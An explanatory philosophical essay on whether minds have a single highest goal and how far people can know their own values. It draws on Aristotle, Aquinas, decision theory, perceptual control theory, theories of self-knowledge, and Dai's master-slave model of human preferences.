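# Whether a mind has a highest goal, and how far it can know its own values

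## How goals can be arranged, and what it means to know them

People want many things for the sake of something else. A student revises to pass an exam, and wants to pass so that she can become a nurse. Philosophers since Aristotle have disagreed about whether all such chains end in a single goal that serves no further one. Psychologists have studied how well people know their own goals. Both lines of work bear on whether a mind has a highest goal and, if so, whether the conscious part of that mind can find and examine that goal.

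### Means and ends

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who also writes about rationality, opens *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) with the example of someone who wants to enjoy some chocolate. The supermarket that sells it is a drive away, and getting into the car requires a key, so this person pockets the car keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, and the person takes the keys out again. The keys, the car and the road are unchanged, but the person wanted them only as a way to get chocolate, and they no longer serve that purpose.

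An instrumental goal is something a person wants because it helps bring about something else. A final goal (Yudkowsky's word is "terminal") is something a person wants for its own sake. The keys and the drive are instrumental, and enjoying the chocolate is the natural candidate for the final goal. The earthquake suggests a rough way to tell the two apart, which is to ask whether the person would still want a thing if it no longer led to its usual consequences.

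The test can mislead, because a person may give up a final goal when pursuing it would do too much harm to other things they value. Yudkowsky's other example is a man who wants to give his sister penicillin to cure her pneumonia, and who wants her to live for its own sake. If her survival would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would withhold the drug. That wouldn't show that he had valued her life only as a means, since he also cares about other things, which in this case outweigh her life.

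A thing can also be both means and end. The University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values*, a page of teaching material, defines the two kinds of value so that they can overlap. Health, for example, might be worth having in itself and also useful for keeping a job. A final goal is therefore not always a top-level goal, meaning one that serves no further goal. Tucker's *From an Axiological Standpoint* separates three accounts of "final value": value that is not instrumental, value that a thing has as an end, and value that does not derive from any other value. Only the third puts a thing at the top of a chain. Some philosophers also distinguish final value from "intrinsic" value, which *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) describes as value that depends on a thing's internal properties. A ring may matter to its owner for its own sake because a grandmother wore it,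 which is a fact about the ring's history rather than its internal properties.

Ordinary English blurs all this, since people "want" penicillin and "want" a living sister with the same verb. Yudkowsky therefore builds a toy decision system out of four parts: a list of actions, a list of outcomes, the probability of each outcome given each action, and a utility function, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number so that the agent's preferences follow the order of the numbers. The expected utility of an action $A$ is the sum, over all outcomes $O$, of probability times utility:

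$$EU(A) = \sum_{O} P(O \mid A)\, U(O)$$

Suppose a brother assigns utility 1 to his sister living and 0 to her dying. If he believes she has a 0.9 chance of living with a penicillin injection and a 0.3 chance without it, the injection has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and doing nothing has 0.3, so he chooses the injection. The injection's utility is derived from the utility of her living and his beliefs about penicillin. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the injection's utility would fall, but the utility of her living would stay at 1.

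The toy system contains no instrumental goals, because actions lead directly to outcomes. The sister's recovery followed by the black hole counts as one outcome, with one number. Instrumental goals appear when a planner represents the intermediate events. If being in the car reliably leads to the shop, the planner can treat being in the car as a target and work out separately how to reach it, which saves a great deal of computation. Yudkowsky holds that instrumental goals exist only for that saving. Being in the car stops being a useful target if the car no longer runs or the police arrive, which is why nobody gets into a car by ripping off the door with a steam shovel.

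### Why a utility function is not a hierarchy

In a strict hierarchy, every goal serves one above it, up to a single goal that serves no other. We can draw each goal as a dot, with an arrow to every goal it serves. If the number of goals is finite, any path up the arrows either stops at a goal that serves no other or loops back to one it has already passed. Aristotle's regress argument is meant to show that such paths must stop somewhere. Even if they all do, different paths could stop at different goals, so there might still be no single highest goal.

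Engineers routinely plan with the looser arrangement. The Journal of Petroleum Technology works through a pipeline decision in which preventing accidents may help to save lives, protect the environment and keep the pipeline running, and a running pipeline holds down repair costs and brings in revenue. Lives, environment, costs and revenue are among the "fundamental" objectives, and the engineers can compare designs without naming a goal that all four serve. They must leave accident prevention out of the final score because they already count its worth under lives and environment. *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, on the online reference site Arbital, also warns against such double counting. Revenue is surely a means to something else for the company's owners, but people call some goals terminal only relative to the goals beneath them, as a wiki page on the Alignment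 Forum, a website for AI alignment research, notes.

One could argue that anyone with a utility function must have a strict hierarchy of goals, with "maximise utility" at the top. The Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value* comes close to this argument. It says that if an artificial general intelligence has a utility function, its terminal value is to maximise that function, but that nobody knows how far the concept applies to organic beings.

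The mathematics does not support this step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a utility function can represent a person's preferences over a finite set of options exactly when those preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the person can rank any two options, ties included. They are transitive if a person who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. These conditions restrict how the person ranks the options but do not restrict the reasons for the ranking.

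In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can measure how strong her preferences are by offering her a choice between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok sits at 3/4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. A scale with Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 describes her preferences equally well, so the numbers are hard to see as amounts of something she wants. She might like Cardiff because an old friend lives there and Bangkok for the food, with no deeper goal that friendship and food both serve. Analysts who use multiple-criteria methods model such cases directly by combining a separate ranking for each thing that matters into one overall ranking.

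Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a philosopher who claims that a mother helps her son only for the sake of her own happiness. If she dies pushing him out of the path of a truck, the philosopher answers that she must still have valued that choice above the others. But every agent in the model ranks its chosen action highest, whatever it cares about. She ranks actions by their expected utility, but her aim depends on the utilities she assigns to outcomes, and the outcome she aimed at was her son's survival. Likewise, "she maximises utility" describes how she chooses given her ends and does not add another end.

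Some versions of the theory do not need a layer of final goals. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 version is the best known, distinguished the utility of ultimate outcomes from the expected utility of acts, but Richard Jeffrey dropped the distinction. For Jeffrey, the desirability of a state of affairs is the probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of the different ways it could come true. Each of those ways can split into further ways without ever reaching an ultimate outcome. A single top-level goal that comes in measurable amounts would produce an ordering of options, and so a utility function, but having a utility function does not imply having such a goal.

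Moral philosophers have a parallel dispute about how many basic values there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes foundational pluralism, the view that there are several basic values with nothing above them, from the milder view that people choose among many values which all matter because they contribute to one deeper value. Two points from that debate also apply to personal goals. "Well-being" may be a collective name for things like pleasure, health and a sense of achievement, in which case someone who claims to pursue only well-being has several goals. And a person with one ultimate value might achieve more of it by thinking about friendship or knowledge instead. The words people use when they deliberate are therefore weak evidence of how many ultimate goals they have, whether they name one goal or several.

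### Three meanings of "hierarchy"

In a hierarchy of goals, some goals can serve as means to others, but philosophers also use the word "hierarchy" for desires about desires. For example, a woman who enjoys gossip may wish that she did not. Harry Frankfurt based a well-known account of what it is to be a person on wishes of this kind. Her wish is about her enjoyment of gossip, but she does not gossip in order to fulfil the wish, so the two are not related as means and end. Someone could have desires about her desires without having a highest goal, and vice versa.

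A third use concerns control, meaning which process in a nervous system can start, stop or redirect another. The reflex that jerks a hand away from a hot pan overrides the cook's plan to carry the pan to the table, but the reflex is not the purpose of cooking. Control can also be circular, as when one circuit in an animal can suppress a second, the second can suppress a third, and the third can suppress the first. In *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch argued that six neurons are enough to produce circular preferences. An organism with such a net has what he called a "heterarchy" of values and no *summum bonum*, or highest good. Its preferences are not transitive, so no utility function represents them. In this case a fact about control does bear on the ordering of preferences, but the connection has to be argued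 for.

### Three ways of knowing a value

Suppose a person does have final goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) surveys many accounts of how people know their own minds, and for our purposes they fall into three groups.

The traditional answer is introspection, which gives one knowledge of one's own mental states that does not depend on evidence an onlooker also has. Some philosophers think of it as direct contact with the state, others as an inner monitoring mechanism somewhat like perception. Direct contact is most plausible for sensations such as pain, where how the sensation seems and how it is may be the same. It is less plausible for desires, because they consist partly of dispositions, and it is not obvious that one can detect a disposition by introspection. Wanting lemonade, for example, is partly being disposed to go to the refrigerator if one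 believes there is lemonade in it.

It can also be hard to tell whether a goal is *final*, because that depends on whether someone would still want it if its consequences changed. Yudkowsky observes that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel different as moral beliefs, although the first is plainly a means. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that reducing crime is itself a means to human lives and happiness. He thinks that people can often trace such links by putting dilemmas to themselves ("would you do X if Y?"), but he calls this "error-prone" and adds that people probably do not store the whole history of how their values arose. Asking what a thing is for can also turn one apparent goal into several. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in the MIT Sloan Management Review, the decision analyst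 Ralph Keeney gives the example of people who draw up air-pollution standards. They usually concentrate on parts per million of each pollutant, but if they questioned those affected, they would find concerns about health, visibility and jobs.

A person can also infer a value. In its pure form, self-inference means working out one's own motives from one's conduct and circumstances, as an onlooker would. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that self-knowledge differs from knowledge of others at most in degree, since we are always around to watch our own behaviour. In practice, people often also draw on inner speech and feelings that no onlooker could observe. In an example from Krista Lawlor, Katherine is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" go through her mind. The words alone do not tell her whether she wants a second child or is daydreaming. She imagines holding a newborn,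 notices that this makes her happy, and infers that she does want one.

The last way to know one's goals is to decide on them. Richard Moran starts from a remark by Gareth Evans that if you are asked whether you believe there will be a third world war, you think about world affairs, not about yourself. Moran's explanation is that people are responsible for their attitudes and may assume that their reasons shape those attitudes, so they can legitimately learn what they believe by weighing the reasons. Victoria McGeer extends a related idea to wants. Saying "I want to go to the beach" commits a person to acting accordingly, and people can make such statements true by living up to them. The standard worry is that weighing the reasons may produce a new attitude instead of revealing an old one. This matters much more to someone who asks which goal has guided her for the past ten years than to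 someone who asks what to care about from now on. Some philosophers hold that different mental states call for different methods, so there is no need to choose one method for every case.

### Arrangement and access

How a mind's goals fit together and how well that mind can know them are separate questions. A simple chess program that tries to keep its pieces three turns ahead does so in order to win, so its goals form a hierarchy, but it has no self-knowledge. A person might be devoted to her children and to mathematics, with no further goal behind either, and know this about herself. The Alignment Forum's wiki claims both that humans cannot fully introspect their terminal values and that those values often contradict one another and change over time. Either claim could be true without the other. Someone who looks for a highest goal in herself and finds none may not have one, or may have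 one she cannot detect by introspection.

Four positions combine answers to the two questions. The oldest holds that a person has one highest goal and can find it by reflection. The second accepts that there are highest goals but holds that they are hidden from the conscious mind, which is aware only of the wants they produce. The third denies that there is a highest goal and describes a mind as a collection of goals, or of parts with their own goals, with nothing above them. The fourth holds that people settle their values by reflecting on them, so before they reflect there may be no complete answer about what they value. Its defenders distinguish how goals are arranged from how well they can be known, but think that examining one's goals can change their arrangement.

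## The case for one highest goal that reflection can find

The oldest of the four positions is that of Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*. He starts from crafts that serve other crafts. Bridle-makers work for riders, cavalrymen ride for their general, and the general aims at victory. People pursue the lesser aims for the sake of the greater one, so the greater one matters more. Aristotle then argues for a final end in a single long sentence, which we can set out in steps:

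1. People choose some things for the sake of other things.
2. If they chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on to infinity.
3. In that case desire would be "empty and vain".
4. Desire is not empty and vain. (Aristotle leaves this step unstated.)
5. So there is at least one thing that people do not choose for the sake of something else.
6. If there is an end that people desire for itself, and for the sake of which they desire everything else, that end is the chief good.

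He adds that knowing the chief good would help people to live well, as a target helps an archer.

Later in the book Aristotle identifies this end as happiness, by which he means living well over a complete life. He gives two tests for it. The first is that the end must be final without qualification, which means that people always choose it for itself and never for anything else. Honour, pleasure and virtue fail this test because people choose them partly in the hope of being happy. People would still choose them if nothing came of them, so they are final goals, but not top-level goals. The second test is that the end must be self-sufficient, which means that it is enough by itself to make a life lack nothing. Aristotle thinks happiness passes both.

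Aristotle admits that calling happiness the chief good sounds like a platitude. People agree on the word but disagree about what happiness is, and the same man may identify it with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor. To find his own answer, Aristotle asks what is distinctive of human beings, settles on reason, and concludes that the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue. This is reflection on human life in general, and he doesn't think everyone can benefit from it. Students need good habits before they start, and those who simply follow their passions will gain nothing from his lectures.

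### Whether all the chains end in one place

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), is among the philosophers who accuse Aristotle of a simple logical mistake, that of moving from "every chain stops somewhere" to "there is one place where they all stop". Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, illustrates the mistake with families: all fathers have a child, but there is no child that all fathers have. If $S(x,y)$ means that the chain starting from action $x$ stops at end $y$, then

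$$\forall x\,\exists y\; S(x,y) \quad \text{does not entail} \quad \exists y\,\forall x\; S(x,y)$$

One reply is that Aristotle never drew this conclusion. Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, reads the sentence as showing only that people must desire something for itself, and suggesting that it would be useful to know if there were just one such thing. Step 6 does begin with "if", and Aristotle later says that if there are several final ends, the good will be the most final of them. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* offers a similar defence, in which each branching tree of purposes has one highest good but there may be more than one tree. Both readings clear Aristotle of the mistake but leave him without a proof that a person has a single highest goal.

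Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, finds a valid argument in the sentence by treating it as two separate assumptions. The first is that there is an end for the sake of which people pursue everything else. The second is that there is an end which people do not pursue for the sake of anything else. If happiness satisfies the first assumption, people pursue wealth, honour and every other end for the sake of happiness, so no end except happiness can satisfy the second. Since the second assumption says that some end does, that end must be happiness. No other end can satisfy the first assumption either, because people would then pursue happiness for the sake of that end, which contradicts the previous step.

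The proof explains why an end that everything serves would be the one highest end, but it assumes that such an end exists. Aristotle supports that assumption by pointing to the ordering of the crafts, which he thinks leads up to politics. Hardie objects that crafts can serve each other. Bridle-makers may ride to work, and engineers use mathematicians' techniques while helping to create the wealth that gives mathematicians time to think. People also ride because they enjoy it.

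Vranas finds another gap between steps 2 and 5, because a chain of purposes could run in a circle. Someone might work to earn money, spend the money on exercise, and exercise to stay fit for work. The chain is finite, yet every goal in it serves another. Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe reply that a person who wants none of these things for its own sake gains nothing she really wants by going round the circle. But Vranas's answer allows that she might also enjoy the exercise for its own sake. Her desires would then have a point, even though none of the three is a top-level goal.

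The most influential reply treats the highest end as a combination of many goods. Hardie distinguishes a dominant end, a single prized object such as philosophy or fame, from an inclusive end, a plan for achieving one's various aims together. Very few people have a dominant end; he suggests Disraeli's political ambition and Henry James's devotion to the novel as possible examples. An inclusive end is more common, since anyone can notice that chasing one object too hard endangers others. Hardie thinks that Aristotle confused the two and mostly favoured the dominant kind. Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, argues that Aristotle meant the inclusive kind. On this reading, friendship and knowledge are parts of a happy life, so people can pursue them both for the sake of happiness and as ends in themselves. Scholars still disagree about which reading is right. Baker (2021), in *A Monistic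 Conclusion to Aristotle's Ergon Argument*, argues that Aristotle's definition of the human good singles out theoretical wisdom.

An inclusive end avoids the objection about chains, but "happiness", like "well-being", may be only a collective name for several goals. Hardie's version adds a wish that the goals fit together, so a woman who values both friendship and music might give up some music to keep a friend. This wish goes beyond the separate goals, but she doesn't value the friend merely as a contribution to an orderly plan. Her trade-offs don't require a deeper goal either, since a utility function could describe them without one. Aristotle may also have been giving advice. Hardie quotes a passage from the *Eudemian Ethics* in which Aristotle calls it a sign of great folly not to organise one's life around some end, and this advice would be pointless if everyone already did so.

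### Aquinas on why there can be only one

In the *Summa Theologiae*, his thirteenth-century theology textbook, Thomas Aquinas begins the part on human action by asking whether human life has a last end. He then asks, as a separate question, whether one person can have several. His argument that a last end exists is another regress. The end is what first moves someone to want the means, so without a last end nobody would want anything. Likewise, without a first step nobody would begin to act.

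*Whether one man can have several last ends?* gives three arguments that a person can have only one. Before making them, Aquinas presents objections. One is Augustine's report that some people placed the last end in four things at once: pleasure, repose, the gifts of nature, and virtue. Another is that accepting one thing as a last end does not seem to exclude a second thing that is not opposed to it.

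Aquinas's first argument is that everyone desires their own complete good. A last end must leave nothing else to want. If a person needed something else as well, it would be incomplete, so two things cannot each be the complete good. Aquinas answers the example from Augustine by saying that those people saw the four things as parts of one perfect good. This is close to the inclusive end and has the same weakness. There can be at most one complete good, but someone with several final goals need not be aiming at a complete good.

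The second argument is that the will must start from something people desire by nature, just as reasoning starts from something they know by nature. Froelich, in *Ultimate End and Common Good In Summa Theologiae, Secunda Pars*, quotes Aquinas as calling the ultimate end the "point of departure" for rational appetite. Aquinas adds that a nature tends towards only one thing, so the will has only one starting point. Readers who think human nature includes several independent drives will reject that premise, and the argument gives them little reason to accept it.

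In his third argument, Aquinas says that actions get their kind from their ends. He argues that everything a person wills belongs to one broad kind, because people will things as good, so one last end must account for that kind. But things can belong to one kind without sharing a single end. Green discusses a proposal to treat "the good" in Aristotle's opening lines as a general property that particular goods share, as red and blue things share the property of being coloured. In that sense, all of a person's aims could be good without leading to any one good thing.

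Aquinas also holds that people want everything they want either as their complete good, which is their last end, or as leading to it. They need not have the last end in mind each time, just as a traveller does not think of his destination at every step. So someone who isn't thinking about a highest goal may still have one. Aquinas also distinguishes the idea of a last end from the thing in which a person looks for it. Everyone wants fulfilment, but one person looks for it in riches and another in pleasure. Reflection can easily find a highest goal if it is described only as "my complete good", but it is much harder to find out what that good would consist in, which is what someone asking about her highest goal usually wants to know.

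### Hierarchies of control in psychology

Some psychologists have built similar models of behaviour. In his perceptual control theory, published in 1973, William Powers argued that a person compares what she perceives with a reference value, the state she is trying to perceive, and acts to reduce the difference. He rejected the idea that the brain commands the muscles to produce particular actions. The same muscle tension can move an arm differently depending on its position and load, so no fixed command would reliably produce one result.

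Suppose that a woman is holding a pan 10 centimetres above the hob. Let $p$ be the height she perceives, $r$ the reference value, $d$ the effect of outside disturbances, and $G$ the strength of her response to any difference between $r$ and $p$. If we measure everything in centimetres of height, the simplest version of the loop is

$$p = G(r-p)+d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p=\frac{Gr+d}{1+G}$$

With $G = 100$ and no disturbance, the pan settles at about 9.90 centimetres, and her muscles supply 9.90 centimetres of lift. If someone then ladles in enough soup to lower the pan by 5 centimetres if her effort stayed the same, her muscles supply 14.85 centimetres of lift and the pan sinks only to 9.85. Her effort rises by half while the height hardly changes, so someone watching only her muscles would miss that she was trying to keep the pan at a particular height.

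In Powers's hierarchy only the lowest loops drive muscles. Each loop above them acts by setting the reference values for the level below. The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier applied this idea to personality and everyday goals. Suppose that the woman with the pan thinks of herself as a good friend, and a friend of hers has flu. A simplified hierarchy might look like this:

| Level | What she monitors | Reference value |
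|---|---|---|
| Self-image | What kind of person she is | A good friend |
| Principle | How she treats her friends | Helps them when they are ill |
| Programme | Progress with this evening's errand | Soup cooked and delivered |
| Sequence | The movements of serving | Grip, lift, carry, pour |
| Position | Height of the pan | 10 cm above the hob |
| Muscle | Tension in her arm | Enough to hold that height |

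When she hears about the flu and realises she has done nothing, she sees a gap between her behaviour and the friend she wants to be. She closes it by applying the principle of helping, in this case by taking round some soup. This programme involves choices, such as what to cook if the shop has no leeks, whereas lifting and pouring are mostly automatic. Her arm adjusts its tension to keep the pan at the right height. Delivering the soup is also part of being a good friend, so the upper rows resemble Ackrill's parts of happiness more than a chain of separate causes.

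Carver and Scheier place an ideal self at the top, but they allow that the ideal of a relationship or of a society could be at the same level. Powers calls the highest level "system concepts", and a person can have several of those too. The woman may also want to be a good mother, and her son may have a concert at seven o'clock, when she planned to deliver the soup. Her two ideals then set different reference values for where she should be, and there is no higher loop to resolve the conflict. *Introduction to Modern Psychology*, a textbook based on Powers's theory, has a chapter on such conflicts between control systems and on how the upper levels reorganise.

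The models also leave open where the highest reference values come from, since no level above can set them. Powers proposes that when basic bodily variables drift too far from the values needed for survival, the person's control systems change largely at random until the problem eases. A highest value that arose this way would have a cause, but perhaps no reason that the person could find by reflection. Carver and Scheier add that people often carry out a programme, such as doing the laundry because it is Sunday, with no principle in view. Their model therefore allows for a highest goal without implying that every action serves one. Experiments on hierarchical planning test more directly whether people organise their actions in levels.

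### Asking "why?" and considering what is desirable

The table suggests looking for a highest goal by starting from an action and repeatedly asking "why?". She lifts the pan to serve the soup, serves the soup to help her friend, and helps her friend because she wants to be good to the people she loves. If we ask why she wants that, she may say that she just does. In *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's book, Thompson (1998) explains that a person reasons from end to means, and these questions trace that reasoning backwards. Anscombe rejected the proof of a single final end, but she thought that intentional action could not exist without some chains of reasons. If people could only ever answer "for no particular reason", the question "why?" would have no use.

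The method can fail in several ways. The answers may branch, because she also made the soup to use up some vegetables. They may stop because she can't put the next reason into words or is tired of being asked, so her last answer is only the last reason she could give. And if someone presses her about friendship, she will probably say that it makes life better, without mentioning her own mind.

Alex Byrne argues in *Knowing What I Want* that people normally learn what they want this way. He builds on Evans's remark about the third world war, and begins with a rule for belief: if something is the case, believe that you believe it. The rule works even though many things are true that nobody believes, because a person can only apply it to things she already takes to be true, so the belief it gives her about herself will be correct. It would not help her learn what a colleague believes, which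 explains why people can know their own beliefs in a way that they cannot know anyone else's.

Byrne then looks for a similar rule for desire. When a companion asks whether he would like the Indian restaurant across the street or the sushi bar across town, he thinks about the food, the décor and the journey. He first tries the rule "if an option is the best one, believe that you want it". But he may prefer Indian food and still want sushi, and he wouldn't learn that he wants sushi by following the rule. Or he may dislike both cuisines and the companion, and go to the Indian restaurant only because refusing would cause offence. Going would then be the best option, so the rule would lead him to believe wrongly that he wants to go. Byrne therefore replaces "best" with "desirable", in the ordinary sense of pleasant or excellent, and the rule becomes "if doing something is a desirable option,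 believe that you want to do it".

Byrne responds to the worry that people can't tell what is desirable without already knowing what they want. When deciding whether to join a philosophical discussion, he says, he would consider whether his remarks might win applause or whether he might embarrass himself, but not whether he wanted to join in. He grants that liking Indian food may count in favour of an Indian restaurant, but says that liking a food is different from wanting to eat it, and that people find out what they like by attending to the taste.

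Other philosophers doubt that the account works for desire. In *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), a review of Byrne's later book, Crispin Wright notes that Evans never suggested extending his idea to the whole mind. Roche defends a version for desire in *Introspection, transparency, and desire* (2023), but acknowledges that philosophers tend to be sceptical. A related dispute concerns Moran's view that people can know their attitudes by making up their minds. Webber (2016) thinks this view can cover desires only if people already have another way of knowing their desires.

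### Listlessness and craving

Byrne considers a case in which someone judges an activity desirable but doesn't want to do it. He imagines lying miserably on a sofa on a sunny day, knowing that he would enjoy a bike ride by the river and that it would cheer him up, but having no desire to go. His rule would lead him to believe falsely that he wants to go cycling. Byrne replies that the rule is still a good one, because people's desires usually match what they think desirable, and that other information can override it. Here he knows that he intends to stay on the sofa, that he can't do both, and that staying has nothing to recommend it, so he can conclude that he doesn't want to go, because if he did, he would get up.

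This is a sensible way to reach the right answer, but it depends partly on his conduct. A friend who knew that the bicycle was ready and that he saw no merit in the sofa could draw the same conclusion. So when judgement and desire differ, Byrne's thinker relies on something close to self-inference. Asking him why anyone would go cycling works no better, because he can give a full chain of reasons leading up to health and enjoyment without being motivated by any of them.

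In a craving, a person still wants something they no longer judge desirable. A man who has given up smoking may think that a cigarette would be bad for him and wouldn't even taste nice, yet want one badly and know that he does. Byrne doesn't discuss cravings, and he proposes a further rule that makes this case harder for him: if an option is undesirable, believe that you do not want it. If the man followed that rule, he would falsely conclude that he didn't want the cigarette.

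Byrne could reply that his rules describe only how people usually know their desires. He could also point out that some cravings involve expected pleasure. Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, describes a hungry person who studies a menu to find out what she wants, ignoring cost and nutrition and considering only what would be delicious. A smoker who looked forward to the taste could discover his craving in the same way. But this doesn't help with the man who expects no pleasure. He may simply feel the pull, or notice that he keeps walking past the tobacconist. Lauren Ashwell accepts that people sometimes learn their desires from behaviour, as when someone realises from his nervousness that he is attracted to a person.

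If we ask the smoker why he wants the cigarette, he may say "I just do", as the woman eventually did about friendship. But he would hardly call smoking his highest goal. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know what else he does for the sake of smoking and what else she does for the sake of friendship, and we can't learn that from "I just do".

Byrne's rule also leaves open which goal is highest. The woman can consider friendship and learn that she wants it. To learn that it is her highest goal, she would also have to establish that she doesn't want it as a means to anything else and that her other goals serve it. She can't learn how her desires depend on one another in this way just by considering how good friendship is. She might also judge friendship the best thing in life but spend most of her evenings pursuing her ambitions. By weighing what is desirable, she would then learn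 what she thinks is most worth wanting, which may not be the goal that guides her conduct.

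## The case for highest goals hidden from the conscious mind

If we keep asking the woman with the soup why she wants to be good to the people she loves, she eventually says that she just does. Defenders of the second position think she may have further goals that she isn't conscious of. Being good to the people she loves could then be a means to something she has never noticed wanting, and asking "why?" again would not reveal it.

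Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) describes a mind of this kind in enough detail to show how it would work. Dai, a computer engineer, drew heavily on the writings of the economist Robin Hanson. Dai presented this mind as a toy model for testing proposals to work out people's preferences and restate them in a consistent form.

### A mind in two parts

The model divides a person into two parts with separate goals. The "master" stands for the unconscious parts of the mind, and its final goals are health, sex, status and power. The "slave" stands for the conscious parts, and its final goals are pleasure, the absence of pain, and any others the master has given it.

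The conscious part chooses everything the person does. The unconscious part can influence those choices only by rewarding or punishing the conscious part with pleasure and pain, or by rewriting the conscious part's final goals. The conscious part is normally unaware of either influence. It learns which events tend to bring pleasure and finds that its interests sometimes change for no apparent reason.

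Dai's example is a number theorist. The unconscious part makes him obsessed with number theory because he can gain status as a mathematician. As far as he knows, he wants to prove theorems for their own sake, and if a colleague accuses him of seeking status, he denies it honestly, since the conscious part controls what he says. Suppose his best results are behind him and he could gain more status in public life. The unconscious part replaces the goal, and one day he has a revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that he should go into politics and philanthropy. Dai had Bertrand Russell in mind. If we kept asking him "why?", his reasons would end at mathematics before the change and at helping people after it, but they would never reach status.

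The test from Yudkowsky's chocolate example also gives a misleading result here. If number theory stopped bringing status, the number theorist would keep wanting to prove theorems until the unconscious part changed his goals. Number theory is a final goal for the conscious part but an instrumental goal for the person as a whole.

Dai's model has four final goals and no single highest one. Dai says that a relatively simple utility function could represent the four, but such a function would not add a fifth goal that they serve.

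Dai thinks the model accounts for several familiar features of human preferences. People want pleasure, but most would refuse to have their brains wired to feel it constantly, and they find it hard to say why. In the model, someone wired this way would have little chance of sex, status or power, so the unconscious part of the mind gives the conscious part a final goal of avoiding such wiring. People who sincerely seek power for altruistic reasons often drop those reasons once their power is secure. People also devote themselves to things as different as abstract art, model trains and astronomy.

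None of this is strong evidence for the model, because Dai built it to fit these observations. An unconscious part that can assign any goal could account for almost any hobby. But the model makes one riskier prediction, that people's interests should shift when their opportunities for status shift, even if they don't notice the connection.

### Whose preferences are the real ones

Someone who wanted to help the number theorist get what he wants would have to decide whose preferences to consult. Dai considers three candidates and finds a problem with each.

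One candidate is the whole person, treated as a single agent whose true final goals are those of the unconscious part. Dai compares the conscious part to a subroutine in a larger program. If we looked at the subroutine alone, its assigned task would seem to be its final goal, but we wouldn't count that task among the program's real aims. But only the conscious part is supposed to be conscious, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The conscious part also runs the person's daily life and could break free of the unconscious part's control. For example, a programmer with an altruistic goal might build an altruistic AI and switch it on before the unconscious part could delete the goal.

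Another candidate is the conscious part alone. Its preferences change, so the answer would depend on whether we asked the number theorist before or after his revelation. This element of chance seems wrong to Dai. One reader replied that people fall in love partly by chance and don't love the person any less when they reflect on it. That is a fair reply to the worry about where a goal came from, but it doesn't settle when we should ask. Another reader pointed out that if we had permanently fixed a boy's conscious preferences, he would always want sweets and computer games and find girls "icky".

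The last candidate is a compromise between the two parts. Dai attributes this view to Hanson and says he does not really understand the reasons for it. A commenter on his post suggests that the conscious part could adopt goals closer to those of the unconscious part. The unconscious part would then need to rewrite the conscious goals less often. The number theorist, for example, might admit to himself that he likes being admired and choose his work accordingly. This might give him some peace of mind, but he might also lose some friends, because people who sincerely profess noble goals attract friends and allies.

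Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, had already discussed a similar choice in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), which is about akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement of what is best. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks. Caplan suggests that the man may simply prefer alcohol to his family, and that he says he wants to change because people pity a repentant drinker and are horrified by an unrepentant one.

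Alexander calls this the Cynic's Theory and contrasts it with the Naive Theory, on which the drinker really wants to stop and an unconscious force takes over his actions. He doubts that most people in this position are lying, because he has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, and dieters who eat a cupcake in secret still feel guilty. If the drinker sincerely believes he wants to stop, then on both theories his conscious mind determines what he says and his unconscious mind determines what he does. The theories differ only in which preference they call real.

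Alexander sides with the conscious mind because it has experiences, can be rational and takes account of morality. Those are reasons to help the drinker stop, but they do not show that a wish to stop explains his behaviour. An economist predicting how much whisky he will buy should look at what he does. The same distinction matters to someone looking for her own highest goal. Her unconscious goals may best explain what she has done so far, but she may have good reason to overrule them in future.

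### Why it might pay to hide a goal from oneself

A mind that misunderstands its own goals will sometimes plan badly, so we need a reason why such ignorance would have survived. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed one in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Animals often gain by deceiving each other, so natural selection favours animals that are good at spotting deception. Someone who knows he is lying may give himself away through small signs of nervousness or effort. Natural selection may therefore also favour some self-deception, which keeps certain facts and motives unconscious so that these signs don't reveal them.

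This would apply especially to status, because people who openly seek it tend to lose it. Dai has since written that morality is largely a status game, and that people seldom discuss this because few want to admit they hold their values to win status.

Alexander (2010), in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, combines the hypothesis with Dai's model. He compares the conscious mind to a public relations agency. It controls speech and sincerely believes that it has only admirable goals. In Dai's model, the conscious part chooses all the person's actions, and Dai says that the model ignores akrasia. In Alexander's version, the unconscious part controls most of what the person does, so people can sincerely profess one goal and pursue another.

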